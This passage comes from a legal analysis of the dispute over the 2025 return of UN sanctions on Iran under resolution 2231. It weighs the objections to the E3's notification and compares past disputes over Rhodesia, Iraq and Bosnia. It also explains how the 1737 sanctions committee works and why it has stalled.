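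Russia rejects this account. In the Russian Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025), the Foreign Ministry stated that the Joint Commission never met to consider the E3's complaint and that the procedure never started. Sedehi also writes that the Commission never convened, but the coordinator's statement about the February meeting makes that hard to accept as it stands. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the Commission met and discussed the subject, but did not conduct those meetings as the stages set out in paragraph 36, with its deadlines and a recorded end. The E3 do not claim that the Advisory Board ever met, although that stage was optional.

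Russia's position predates 2025. On the day of the E3's complaint in January 2020, the German broadcaster DW reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry saw no grounds for it.

Russia also argues that nobody could have started the procedure, because paragraph 36 leaves too much out. The paragraph does not explain when the countdown begins, whether weekends count, or how a complaint passes from one stage to the next. According to the Russian note, the participants first had to fill these gaps by consensus, and the Joint Commission never decided to activate the procedure.

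Under paragraph 36 a participant "could refer the issue to the Joint Commission", which a single state can do. If activation required consensus, as this argument implies, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself. The note is also inconsistent, because its argument implies that nobody was able to start the procedure, yet the Russian Mission to the UN wrote in it that Iran had "exhausted all recourses under paragraph 36" before cutting back its commitments in 2019.

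China's version has a similar problem. China argued in its note that the Joint Commission "cannot effectively work" because of the American withdrawal. If a complainant must complete a procedure before a body that cannot work, no participant could have used snapback at any time after May 2018. China may be content with that result. The Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (2025), dated 28 August, takes much the same view, that nobody could use the dispute procedure against Iran until the effects of the withdrawal had been dealt with. But the resolution contains no such condition, and such a condition would have let one state's departure deprive all the others of snapback.

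### The E3's earlier use of the same argument

The E3 are open to criticism on this point because they faulted Iran for not following the procedure. In a January 2020 statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they wrote that Iran had "never triggered" the dispute mechanism and therefore had "no legal grounds" to reduce its compliance. In August 2025 they made a similar charge, saying that Iran had activated the procedure only in July 2020, more than a year after it stopped complying, and that the participants had never recognised any earlier attempt.

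Iran says it used the procedure first, starting it with a letter of 10 May 2018 and continuing it at meetings on 25 May and 6 July. It says further letters in August and November 2018 and April 2019 gave notice of what would follow. The EU coordinator counts only two activations, by the E3 in January 2020 and by Iran in July 2020. Iran's foreign minister complained about this in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Iranian Mission to the IAEA, 2025). Iran also argued that if an activation counts only when the other participants recognise it, as the E3 maintain, then the E3's own complaint fails because Iran, Russia and China rejected it.

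The E3 can point out that the coordinator acknowledged their complaint the same day, which apparently did not happen with Iran's complaint in 2018. Still, paragraph 36 offers two remedies after the same procedure. A complainant that remains dissatisfied may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both. It is hard to argue that Iran had to finish the procedure before using the first remedy but the E3 did not have to finish it before using the second.

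The E3 can argue that their right to notify rests separately on paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, which is a Council decision and has no procedure attached. But Iran can make the same argument from paragraph 26 of the JCPOA, which records its statement that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds to stop performing and also has no procedure attached. If paragraph 11 exempts the E3 from the procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, then paragraph 26 should exempt Iran, and the E3 were wrong to say in 2020 that Iran had no legal grounds to stop performing.

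This inconsistency weakens the E3's description of Iran's conduct since 2019 as simple lawbreaking. It does not invalidate the notification, because a state that argued badly in 2020 may still be right in 2025.

### Whether the E3 had lost the right to notify

The second objection concerns the E3's own record:

1. A state that does not fulfil its obligations under an arrangement cannot claim rights under it.
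2. The E3 did not fulfil theirs. They went along with American sanctions after 2018, kept their own past Transition Day in 2023 and added new ones.
3. The right to notify the Council is one of the rights under the arrangement.

Therefore the E3 had no standing to notify.

Lawyers call the first premise the clean hands doctrine. Sedehi records that Iran, Russia and China supported it in their joint letter by citing paragraph 91 of the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. The Court wrote there that "a party which disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims to derive from the relationship. In its note of 11 August, Russia instead cited paragraphs 115 and 116, which concern the duty of states to comply with Security Council decisions. That duty supports the E3's case at least as much as Russia's.

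South Africa lost its rights in Namibia because a UN organ found a breach and acted on it. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966 after finding that it had failed in its duties. In 1971 the Court explained why the Assembly could do so. No UN organ has made such a finding about the E3, so Iran, Russia and China have to assume that the E3 lost their rights automatically, based only on the claims of the states accusing them.

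The Court has also been wary of the doctrine. Sedehi notes that it has repeatedly refused to dismiss a claim for unclean hands at the preliminary stage, although it left open whether the argument might count when it decides the merits. One of his examples is *Certain Iranian Assets*, in which Iran sued the United States. The United States accused Iran of unclean hands, and Iran argued that this did not bar its claim.

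On the second premise, the E3 maintain that they always kept their commitments. They point out that they left sanctions lifted while Iran went over the limits, and that they set up INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran that avoided American sanctions. Iran replies that INSTEX was symbolic and never handled a meaningful volume of trade. The dispute is partly about what the E3 had promised, because even a government that lifts its own sanctions cannot force its banks and companies to trade with Iran while the United States threatens to punish them.

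Transition Day is a more serious problem for the E3, because they kept their own sanctions in place then. Their letters of August and November 2025 did not address it. They could argue that they withheld further relief because Iran had stopped performing its commitments. But the JCPOA provides for stopping performance as a remedy at the end of the dispute procedure. If the E3 had not completed that procedure by October 2023, this defence is weak and the clean hands objection becomes stronger. If they had, both objections become much weaker.

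The third premise is open to a different reply. The right to notify comes from a Council decision under Article 41 of the Charter, whose purpose is international peace and security, so it is not obviously a private benefit that a party forfeits by misbehaving. Every participant has accused another of breaking the deal, so a strict clean-hands rule could have left nobody able to notify. Sedehi himself thinks the three governments would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith.

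Iran also makes what it calls a "remedy against remedy" argument, that its cuts in compliance were a lawful answer to the American withdrawal and so the E3 cannot punish them as non-performance. This is stronger than the clean hands argument because it does not depend on the E3 having forfeited any right. Paragraph 26 is also broad, since it refers to ceasing performance "in whole or in part".

But the argument holds only if permitted non-performance does not count as non-performance. Paragraph 11 requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance, and it makes no exception for a state that had good reason not to perform. On that reading, both sides may have acted within their rights. Iran stopped observing the limits because it had lost the economic benefits, and the E3 responded by bringing back the sanctions.

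### Whether the E3 acted in bad faith

The last objection is about motive:

1. The JCPOA participants committed themselves to act in good faith, including in any attempt to settle a dispute.
2. The E3 did not want a settlement. They used the threat of sanctions to extract concessions and disregarded Iran's efforts to meet their concerns.
3. A notification made in bad faith has no legal effect.

Therefore the notification had no legal effect.

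Iran's most striking evidence comes from 14 January 2020, the day the E3 opened the dispute procedure, saying they hoped to preserve the deal. In a television interview that day, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said of the JCPOA, "Let's replace it with the Trump deal". Iran's foreign minister quoted the interview in a letter to the coordinator two weeks later. The interview is fair evidence of what one of the three leaders wanted then. However, the E3 stayed in the deal and seven months later opposed the American attempt to end sanctions relief, which they had no reason to do if they wanted the deal to fail.

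Iran's representatives also relied on the inspections agreement that Iran signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Sedehi adds that the Iranian foreign minister claimed to have reached an understanding with his French counterpart two days before the vote of 26 September, which American pressure then undid. Both events came after the E3's notification of 28 August, so at most they show that the E3 should have withdrawn it, not that they sent it in bad faith. But the resolution leaves it to the notifying state to say that an issue has been resolved.

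The threat of sanctions was part of the deal that Iran accepted in 2015, so using it to win concessions is not bad faith in itself. The E3 had also offered more time. The day before the notification, Iran's foreign minister had written that any extension would "set a bad precedent". Iran can answer that the conditions attached to the offer were unreasonable after its nuclear sites had been bombed. That is a respectable political argument, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. Upholding the bad-faith objection would require somebody to decide what the three governments really wanted, and the resolution does not assign that task to anyone.

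An opponent could also reply that good faith is not legally required, because the JCPOA is a political commitment and not a treaty. Sedehi disagrees, citing the preamble, in which the participants "commit to implement this JCPOA in good faith", and the World Court's view that a state can take on obligations in any form if it intends to be bound. Even if he is right, a breach of good faith would not necessarily cancel a notification made under a Council resolution.

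### The American attempt of 2020 compared

On 20 August 2020, days after the Security Council refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran, the United States notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance of the nuclear deal. The United States had left the deal two years earlier, but it argued that it could still give this notice because resolution 2231 names it as a participant, as JURIST's *UN Security Council rejects US request to reimpose Iran sanctions* (2020) partly records.

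| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying states | United States | France, Germany, United Kingdom |
| Had they left the JCPOA? | Yes, in May 2018 | No |
| Council members that rejected the trigger as legally void | 13 of 15 | China and Russia |
| Council vote on continuing relief | None | Four for, nine against, two abstentions |
| Council President's response | Took no action | Put the draft to a vote |

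Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) says that thirteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to the Council's President to oppose the American move. The number that rejected the E3's notification in 2025 is less certain because not all members stated a legal position. Algeria and Pakistan also voted to continue sanctions relief on 19 September, but in the United Nations summary of the debate they argued for more diplomacy and did not call the notification void. Even if all four votes for relief count as rejections, the E3 faced far less opposition than the United States had in 2020.

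Iran and China draw the opposite lesson from 2020. They argue that if disagreement among Security Council members was enough to stop the process then, it should have been enough in 2025, when the members also disagreed. Reuters' *UN council president says no further action on US sanctions move* (2020) reported that Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it was "not in the position to take further action" because the members did not agree.

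The difference between thirteen objections and two matters, but it matters more that resolution 2231 does not make the procedure depend on consensus. If any disagreement about a notification could stop the procedure, Russia or China could always prevent snapback by objecting, and the drafters meant to take that power away. Indonesia's decision in 2020 is easier to defend as a judgment that the United States was no longer a participant than as a rule about consensus, even though Indonesia gave the lack of consensus as its reason.

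Several governments changed their arguments between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the United States claimed that it could still notify the Security Council to bring back sanctions, even though it had left the nuclear deal. Almost everyone rejected that claim, and the United States dropped it under President Biden. It did not need the claim in 2025, because the states that triggered the process, with its support, had never left the deal.

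The E3 were more consistent, but their position in 2020 makes their current case harder to defend. Their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) called the American letter a "purported notification" that was "incapable of having legal effect" because the United States had ceased to be a participant. That reason does not apply to the E3, but they had accepted that a letter can look like a notification without being one, and that other states may say so and act accordingly. Russia and China have treated the E3's own letter this way since 2025. In their letter of 20 November, the E3 answer that such claims undermine the Council's authority and contradict the duty to carry out its decisions. This answer assumes that the notification was valid, which is the point in dispute.

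In a letter, the Russian Mission to the UN (2025) referred members to the legal analysis it had circulated against the United States on 20 August 2020, and argued that the same analysis ruled out a trigger by the E3. Russia was less consistent about timing. On 11 August 2025 it called the resolution's timetable "non-negotiable", but by the end of the month it was proposing to move the end date by six months. Russia could reply that the Council may always change its own timetable by a new decision, but the E3, who had offered an extension in July, could say the same.

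### Settled and unsettled questions

The wording of resolution 2231 settles more of this dispute than the number of letters about it suggests. The three European states were participants in the nuclear deal, because paragraph 10 names them and they never left. Stating that they believed Iran had breached the deal was enough for a notification, and the Council did not have to agree that the notification was valid before it voted.

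The resolution also rules out a compromise in which the sanctions returned in September 2025 and lapsed in October. As the E3 pointed out in their November letter, a valid notification would have cancelled the expiry date. In December 2025 the members were still divided, with the Western states holding that the resolution remained in force and Iran that it had "ceased to have any legal effect", as UN News' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025) reported.

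The resolution does not specify whether a letter counts as a notification if the states that sent it have not completed the JCPOA's procedure. If they had to complete it, paragraph 36 of the JCPOA does not settle whether the complaint of January 2020, the meetings that followed and two years of negotiations were enough.

The objections about clean hands and bad faith have less support in the text. Neither document provides that a participant loses its right to notify by breaking its own commitments, so both objections depend on general principles of law that the World Court has applied cautiously or in quite different circumstances. The E3 have the better case on the operative paragraphs alone, and the exhaustion argument is the one most likely to defeat it. But resolution 2231 contains no procedure that a government convinced by the exhaustion argument could use to challenge a notification.

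## Who can rule on whether a measure still applies

States that disagree about whether a Security Council measure still applies usually have no court that can give a binding answer, unlike a taxpayer and a tax office disputing whether a tax has expired. When governments drafted the UN Charter at San Francisco in 1945, they rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final word on what the Charter means. The Court recalled this in a 1962 opinion on UN expenses and concluded that each UN organ must decide, at least initially, how far its own powers reach.

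The World Court's predecessor held in 1923, in an opinion on the border between Poland and Czechoslovakia, that only a body with the power to change or repeal a rule can give an authoritative interpretation of it. The Council can therefore interpret its own resolutions, but doing so requires a new decision with nine votes and no veto. This rarely helps when the permanent members disagree, because members that cannot agree to end or renew a measure will not agree on a text declaring what it means either.

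Without such a decision, each state acts on its own reading of the resolution. The European Union reimposed its sanctions on Iran on 29 September 2025, while Russia carried on as if nothing had changed. Neither reading is correct just because a government holds it, and a state that misreads a binding resolution breaks its duty under Article 25 of the Charter. But the error has few consequences if nobody can establish it. Sedehi expects that many governments with no strong view may cite the disagreement as a reason not to apply the sanctions at all.

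Courts sometimes rule on these questions indirectly. If a German exporter were charged with shipping missile parts to Iran, a German court would rule under EU and German law, but its ruling would not bind Russia. Two states can also take a dispute to the World Court if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In early March 1992, Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States there under an aviation treaty that all three had joined. The two governments were demanding that Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and the Council had urged it to respond. The Council made the demand binding only at the end of that month, and in 1998 the Court relied on this timing when it held that it could hear the case. The parties dropped it in 2003 before any judgment on the merits. Libya could sue the two governments only because a treaty happened to cover the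 subject, and it could not have sued the Council.

### What the vote of 12 March 2026 decided

The Council's majority has had to use its power over procedure instead. Resolution 1737 of 2006, one of the six in dispute, requires the Iran sanctions committee to report to the Council every 90 days. When the United States held the presidency in March 2026, it put a briefing on the committee into the month's programme of work. According to Security Council Report, Russia and China objected, so the Council adopted no programme, and the United States circulated an informal "plan of work" that included the briefing.

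When the meeting opened on 12 March, Russia argued that the item "Non-Proliferation" had left the Council's agenda on 18 October 2025, together with resolution 2231, and demanded a procedural vote. Eleven members voted to adopt the agenda, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, so the meeting went ahead.

The Council voted to discuss Iran that day under that heading. Russia could not stop the meeting, because adopting an agenda has long counted as procedural. But the vote could not settle whether the sanctions apply, because that is a question of substance, on which Russia and China have a veto. If nine members could decide such questions by calling them procedural, the veto would protect very little. The great powers foresaw this in 1945, and their joint statement at San Francisco provided that the decision on whether a matter is procedural could itself be vetoed,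 which lawyers call the double veto.

A vote to hold a meeting also does not commit a member to one view of the sanctions, because the Council may discuss Iran's nuclear programme whether or not any sanctions exist. According to the United Nations, Liberia's delegate said that his vote reflected "no political alignment" but fidelity to the Charter and to the Council's own decisions, which comes close to a legal position. Pakistan's delegate, who had abstained, said only that the Council was divided, and suggested separating the Iran committee from the others so that the Council could at least appoint chairs for the other committees.

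According to UN Transcripts, the American representative argued that Russia and China's formal objection to the committee's draft report on 6 March "made clear that the 1737 Committee exists and is functional". This does not follow, since a state can object to a report because it thinks the body issuing it does not exist, and Russia and China had repeatedly written to the committee to say so. The argument would also make their veto of September 2026 an admission that the monitoring mandate was still in force. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) described the veto as ending that mandate, but in the Russian and Chinese view there was no mandate left to end.

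Procedural votes may still have some legal weight later. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the World Court wrote that interpreting a Security Council resolution may require looking at the later practice of UN organs and affected states. A series of eleven-to-two votes, all taken on the premise that the item is still on the agenda, is practice of this kind and would help the E3 if the question ever reached the Court.

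### What the World Court could settle

The Court discussed the force of Council resolutions most fully in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. In resolution 276 of January 1970, the Council had declared South Africa's continued presence in the territory illegal and called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. South Africa stayed, and in July the Council asked the Court what legal consequences this had for states.

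South Africa argued that the resolutions behind the request were invalid. The Court replied that it had no power of judicial review or appeal over the decisions of UN organs. It examined the objections anyway, because it could hardly explain a resolution's consequences without considering its validity. It started from the rule that others must presume a resolution valid if a properly constituted organ passes it under the organ's own rules and the organ's president declares it passed. The Court also rejected the argument that a permanent member's abstention defeats a resolution.

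The Court held that the duty in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions is not confined to measures under Chapter VII. Whether a paragraph of a resolution is binding depends on its wording, the debates that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked, and other circumstances. A binding paragraph applies to every UN member, including Council members that voted against it and states with no seat on the Council. The judges found South Africa's presence illegal by thirteen votes to two, and found by eleven to four that UN members had to recognise this and avoid acts implying that it was legal.

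For Iran, the presumption of validity protects resolution 2231 as the Council adopted it in 2015, but nobody disputes that adoption. The presumption is much less useful for the events of September 2025. If the sanctions returned then, it was because the Council failed to adopt a resolution, so there was none for a president to declare passed. The duty to comply is no more useful, since it applies only once a binding measure exists. The Court's method of interpretation is useful, but it could lead a judge to side with either group, because the wording of paragraph 11 favours the E3 while the annexed nuclear deal (JCPOA) gives Russia and China their best argument.

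An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would not bind anyone. Britain and France disagreed with the broad reading of Article 25 of the UN Charter in the Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, and they abstained when the Security Council endorsed the opinion's main conclusions that October. South Africa kept control of Namibia until independence in 1990. The opinion did make it much harder for other governments to treat South African rule there as lawful, and an opinion on Iran might similarly influence states that have not taken sides.

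Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly and the Security Council to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on any legal question. Other UN organs and agencies can do so with the Assembly's authorisation, on questions within the scope of their work. Individual states cannot request an opinion, and neither can the Secretary-General on his own authority.

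The Security Council has requested an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice only once, on Namibia. The Soviet Union and the United Kingdom abstained, so the vote did not test whether a permanent member could veto such a request. The General Assembly is an easier route because no member has a veto there. In October 2008 it voted 77 to 6, with 74 abstentions, to ask the Court about Kosovo. The Court answered 21 months later and interpreted a Security Council resolution in its opinion, although the Council had not asked it to. The General Assembly has also authorised the IAEA to request opinions. The IAEA could ask whether its Director General must still report under the Security Council's resolutions on Iran, since Iran says this duty has ended. To answer, the Court would have to consider whether those resolutions still apply.

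No UN organ appears to have requested an opinion on the Iran sanctions, and neither side has an obvious reason to want one. France told the Council in March 2026 that there was "no legal doubt" about the sanctions' return, and asking a court would weaken that position. Russia, China and Iran could lose, and without a ruling they can act on their own reading at little legal risk.

### The Secretariat's notice and the objections to it

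UN staff, who maintain the committee websites and the sanctions lists, could not wait for a ruling because on the night of 27 September 2025 they had to either restore the Iran list or leave it down. In a notice reproduced by Iran Watch (2025), they stated that all provisions of the six resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time and that the list had been restored with 43 individuals and 78 entities. AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) attributes the text to the office of the Secretary-General's spokesperson.

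The same day, Iran's Permanent Representative to the United Nations protested in *Letter dated 28 September 2025* (2025) that resolution 2231 gives the Secretariat no mandate to determine or announce that old resolutions apply again, and that the Secretariat had "taken sides with the three European countries and the United States". Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) later wrote more generally that the Secretariat "is not a decision-making or interpretive body".

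Iran and Russia also invoked Article 100 of the Charter, under which the Secretary-General and his staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government. Russia had asked the Secretariat to take down the announcement, and in March 2026 it told the Council that the notice and the restored website were illegal.

Article 100 is a poor fit for this complaint because it forbids taking instructions, and neither government has shown that anyone gave any. An official who misreads a resolution without pressure from a government has made a mistake but has not lost his independence. The objection about mandate is stronger. Resolution 2231 does not give the Secretariat the task of certifying that the 30 days have run or that the notification was valid, so the Secretariat's notice can have no more authority than the resolution supplies.

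Iran's best evidence is the Secretariat's conduct in 2020. When the United States claimed to have restored the sanctions that September, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the Council that there appeared to be uncertainty about whether the process had begun, and that he could not act as if there were none. In 2025 two permanent members disputed the process, yet the Secretariat acted. The American trigger met much wider opposition, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but doing so meant judging whether a trigger looked valid, which is what Iran accuses the Secretariat of. The Secretariat could not have avoided that judgment by doing nothing, because leaving the list down would have followed Russia's reading instead of the E3's.

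The Secretariat's later statements have been careful but not neutral. In December 2025 the twentieth report in the series, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), mostly attributed each legal claim to the government that made it. But it also referred, in the Secretary-General's own voice, to "the actions taken by the Secretariat in accordance with resolution 2231", which presupposes that the E3 are right. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, was more direct in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback* (2025). She told the Council that the sanctions "were re-applied on 27 September 2025", and then noted that several states rejected this.

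The Secretary-General's six-monthly reports are part of the dispute because they fall due under resolution 2231, so issuing one implies that at least some of the resolution survived October 2025. The E3 and their allies hold that only the paragraphs on sanctions relief have expired, while Iran holds that nothing is left to report on. Iran objected to the twenty-first report on 29 June 2026, in a letter that Mehr News' *Iran objects UN report on Res. 2231 as SC mandate expired* printed in full. It also rejected the next report, S/2026/948, in a letter of 2 December signed by its chargé d'affaires, Gholamhossein Darzi. The passages that the Tehran Times quoted from this letter repeat the June one almost word for word.

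Western governments treat the Secretariat's conduct as confirmation that the sanctions on Iran apply. France told the Council in March and again in June 2026 that the Secretariat and the IAEA had "taken note of these realities". This legal argument is close to circular, because the Secretariat reached its view by applying paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231, and the dispute is about how to apply them. The Secretariat cannot make the sanctions valid, but its notice matters more in practice than the argument, because it determines what people find when they look the sanctions up. Banks and shipping companies check their customers against the UN list, and a compliance officer in a country with no position of its own will see 121 Iranian names on it.

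### Rhodesia: a claim that sanctions had lapsed

Permanent members have disagreed before about whether a measure was still in force, or whether it required the Council's consent. In 1979, Britain claimed that UN sanctions had ended without a vote.

The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions in 1966 and extended them to almost all trade in 1968, with no end date. In the autumn of 1979, the parties to the war in Rhodesia negotiated at Lancaster House in London. On 12 December, a British governor, Lord Soames, arrived in the capital, Salisbury, and the colony returned to British authority.

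Britain lifted its sanctions that day and told the Council that the situation behind the measures had ended, so it considered member states' duties discharged. The United States followed a few days later. African governments and the Soviet Union replied that only the Council could end sanctions it had imposed, and on 18 December the General Assembly agreed.

The British argument had some appeal, since the Council had acted against a rebellion that was now over. The argument also spared Britain the risk of a Soviet veto. But if sanctions lapse whenever one government judges that they have achieved their purpose, any state that wants to resume trade can make that judgment. This objection was especially strong against Britain, which was both the colonial power and a permanent member of the Council.

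The dispute lasted nine days. On 21 December, when the parties signed the Lancaster House agreement, the Council adopted resolution 460 by thirteen votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining. The resolution called on member states to terminate the sanctions. Because almost everybody wanted the sanctions ended by then, nobody had to concede the legal point. Britain could treat the resolution as a formality after the sanctions had already lapsed, and the African states could treat it as the act that ended them.

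A resolution on Iran could use the same device by ending the six resolutions "to the extent that they apply" and replacing them with new terms. That would first require an agreement on substance. In 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that provided for an end to hostilities and for talks aimed at a non-proliferation agreement within 60 days. When the Council discussed the subject in July, France said such an agreement was essential for lifting sanctions but that Iran had already broken the memorandum, according to Proto Thema's *Συμβούλιο Ασφαλείας ΟΗΕ*. Russia and China still maintained that resolution 2231 had expired.

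### Iraq: a claim that an old authorisation had revived

The argument before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 resembles the snapback dispute more closely, because it was about whether a breach could revive an old Council measure.

In November 1990, resolution 678 authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait from Iraqi occupation and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687, the disarmament resolution of April 1991, also set the terms of the ceasefire. The United States and Britain argued that resolution 687 had suspended the authorisation to use force but not ended it, so a serious enough Iraqi breach would remove the basis of the ceasefire and revive the authorisation. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali had given this view some support after air raids on Iraq in January 1993, when he said that the forces involved had a mandate under resolution 678.

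In resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and agreed to meet to "consider" any further breach. The American ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and France, Russia and China said the same in a joint statement. Those three took this to mean that the use of force would need another Council decision, while the United States and Britain took it to require only another discussion.

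In confidential advice to the prime minister on 7 March 2003, the British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, described the underlying disagreement over who could decide whether Iraq was in breach. Britain had traditionally held that the Security Council must decide. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact each state could assess for itself, and Goldsmith knew of no other government that shared this view. He thought a reasonable case could be made that the authority to use force had revived, but that a further resolution would be the safest course. Britain, the United States and Spain sought one but gave up on 17 March after meeting opposition, including a threatened French veto. That day Goldsmith told Parliament that the authority had revived, and the invasion began three days later.

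No body with the authority to rule on the argument ever did. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, which gave them duties in Iraq without approving the invasion. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal in 2004, so each side could by then quote a different Secretary-General. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law, while the British inquiry that reported in 2016 declined to rule on its legality. The dispute lost its practical importance because one side had the means to act on its interpretation and did so.

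The text gives the E3 much stronger support than Britain and the United States had in 2003. Resolution 2231 states that old measures return and sets out how, whereas resolutions 678 and 687 contain no revival clause, so supporters of revival had to infer one. But the drafters of resolution 2231 in 2015 also relied on a participant's own belief that a breach had occurred, which is closer to the American view in 2003 than to the British one.

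### Bosnia: an interpreter whose appointment is in dispute

The negotiators of the 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, tried to avoid this kind of uncertainty by giving an international official, the High Representative, final authority on the ground to interpret the agreement's civilian provisions. Since 1997, High Representatives have also claimed the power to impose laws and dismiss officials. The High Representative is chosen by the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that oversees the settlement. The Security Council has usually approved the choice by resolution, most recently in 2009.

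In May 2021 the board appointed Christian Schmidt, a former German minister, over Russia's objection. Russia and China have since refused to recognise him because the Council never approved him. Western governments answer that the board's decision is enough and that the Council's approval was customary, not required. The Dayton text allows both views, since it provides for an appointment "consistent with relevant United Nations Security Council resolutions" but does not specify that each appointment needs a resolution.

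On 22 July 2021 Russia and China proposed a resolution that would have accepted Schmidt for one year and then closed his office. Only they voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained. Schmidt took office in August without the Council's approval. In November Russia used its veto power over the yearly renewal of the EU-led peacekeeping force to keep any mention of the High Representative out of the text.

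The question did come before Bosnian judges. Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, the country's Serb-majority entity, maintained that Schmidt had no valid mandate and signed laws that Schmidt had annulled. In February 2025 the state court convicted him of defying the High Representative's decisions, sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. An appeals panel upheld the judgment in August, and the election commission ended his presidency. The court later converted the prison term into a fine. In October the entity's parliament repealed several laws it had passed defying state institutions, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik.

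As a result, neither Russia nor China accepted Schmidt's appointment, and the Council's renewal of the peacekeeping force that autumn did not resolve the matter either. No one could settle the dispute at the UN, but it did limited damage because the office could function without the UN. The board pays for the office, Russia had contributed only a small share, and Bosnian courts and officials carried out the office's decisions. The Iran sanctions committee has no comparable support outside the Council, because its members are the Council's own fifteen members.

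## What happens when a sanctions committee and its monitors stop working

National authorities can enforce the UN sanctions on Iran day to day without consulting the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee. A customs officer in Rotterdam who finds missile parts in a crate, for example, can seize them under Dutch and European law. The committee decides what the resolutions could not settle in advance, such as which companies the asset freeze covers this year, or whether a bank may release money to pay the hospital bill of a customer whose assets are frozen. If the committee stops working, governments that consider the sanctions valid still have to apply them, but the sanctions go out of date and nobody at the UN can answer questions about them.

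### What a committee does and who can stop it

The Council normally creates a new committee for each sanctions regime, and it had ten in 2010, according to a fact sheet by the UN Security Council (2010). The committee for Iran is usually called the 1737 Committee, after the resolution that created it. It adds names to the sanctions list and removes them, handles requests for exemptions, examines alleged violations, and reports to the Council.

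The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to UNSC Resolution 1737* (2007) require consensus for every decision, which in effect gives each of the committee's fifteen members a veto. Panama can block a new listing as easily as Russia, a permanent member, but only during its two-year term on the Council.

The committee can decide in writing, without a meeting. The chair sends a proposal to all members, who have five working days to object, or as few as two in urgent cases. If nobody objects in time, the proposal passes, and the committee ignores late objections. (Sedehi gives the period as ten days, perhaps from a later version of the rules.) After an objection, the members can meet and try again, but they still need consensus. Some newer committees have a further step. The Haiti committee's amended rules, for example, let the chair refer a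 blocked matter to the Security Council (UN Security Council, 2023). Referral can help overcome an elected member's objection, but a permanent member can still veto the proposal in the Council.

| Decision | What it takes | What follows if one member refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chair | Agreement among all fifteen Council members, normally on one package for all committees | No committee has a chair |
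| Approving a meeting's agenda | Consensus | The committee cannot start its business |
| Listing, delisting, adopting a report | Consensus, often through the written procedure | The list stays as it is and the report remains a draft |
| Appointing the experts | Consensus, by practice | The panel has a mandate but no members |
| Renewing the experts' mandate | A Council resolution with nine votes and no veto | The mandate ends on its date, if the member is a permanent one |

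Exemptions from the asset freeze follow different rules. Under resolution 1737, a government that wants to release frozen money for basic expenses such as food, rent or medical treatment only has to notify the committee. It can then release the money unless the committee decides against it within five working days, and the text suggests that this decision would itself need consensus. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval, so one objection blocks them. Payments due under contracts made before the listing need only ten working days' notice. Routine payments can therefore still go ahead when committee members disagree.

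A name stays on the sanctions list until all fifteen committee members agree to remove it, so a stalled committee cannot remove someone listed by mistake. It also cannot add a new company that a procurement network has registered under a new name. The list the Secretariat restored in September 2025 has as many names as the one the Council retired in January 2016. The older list included the general Qasem Soleimani and the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who both died in attacks in 2020.

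### The committee without a chair

In September 2025, before the sanctions were due to return, Security Council Report (2025) relayed analysts' warnings that China and Russia might object to reviving the committee and appointing experts, which would complicate implementation even if the sanctions were binding.

An essay in Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how a dispute over one committee held up the appointment of chairs for all the others. Elected members chair nearly all the Council's committees and working groups. Each year they divide the posts among themselves and send the permanent members a list. The members treat the list as a package, so no appointment is final until all of them are. The list for 2026 was ready by October 2025. The United States at first opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, which Colombia dropped in December.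 The remaining dispute was over the Iran committee. Russia and China hold that this committee no longer exists and would not accept a package that included it, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States insisted on including it.

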